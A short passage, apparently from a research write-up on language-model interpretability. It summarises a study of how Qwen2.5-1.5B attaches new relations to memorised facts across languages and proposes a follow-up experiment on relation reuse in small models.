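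A model can also attach a new relation to facts it has memorised. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 facts per relation, using an arbitrary token in place of the relation's name. It then taught the model what the token meant with English prompts about 50 of these facts. The model could not recall the other 50 facts in another language if the entities' names were different in that language. This suggests the memorised facts remained tied to particular names, although the experiment did not use linear probes.

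The small models could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train one on people's countries of birth and each country's continent, then freeze the selector. Next, they could learn a signal for a new relation, continent of birth, using examples from half the people, and test it on the other half. This would show whether the model can reuse what its vectors already contain. Repeating the test with random answers would show how much of any success depends on the connection between the relations.
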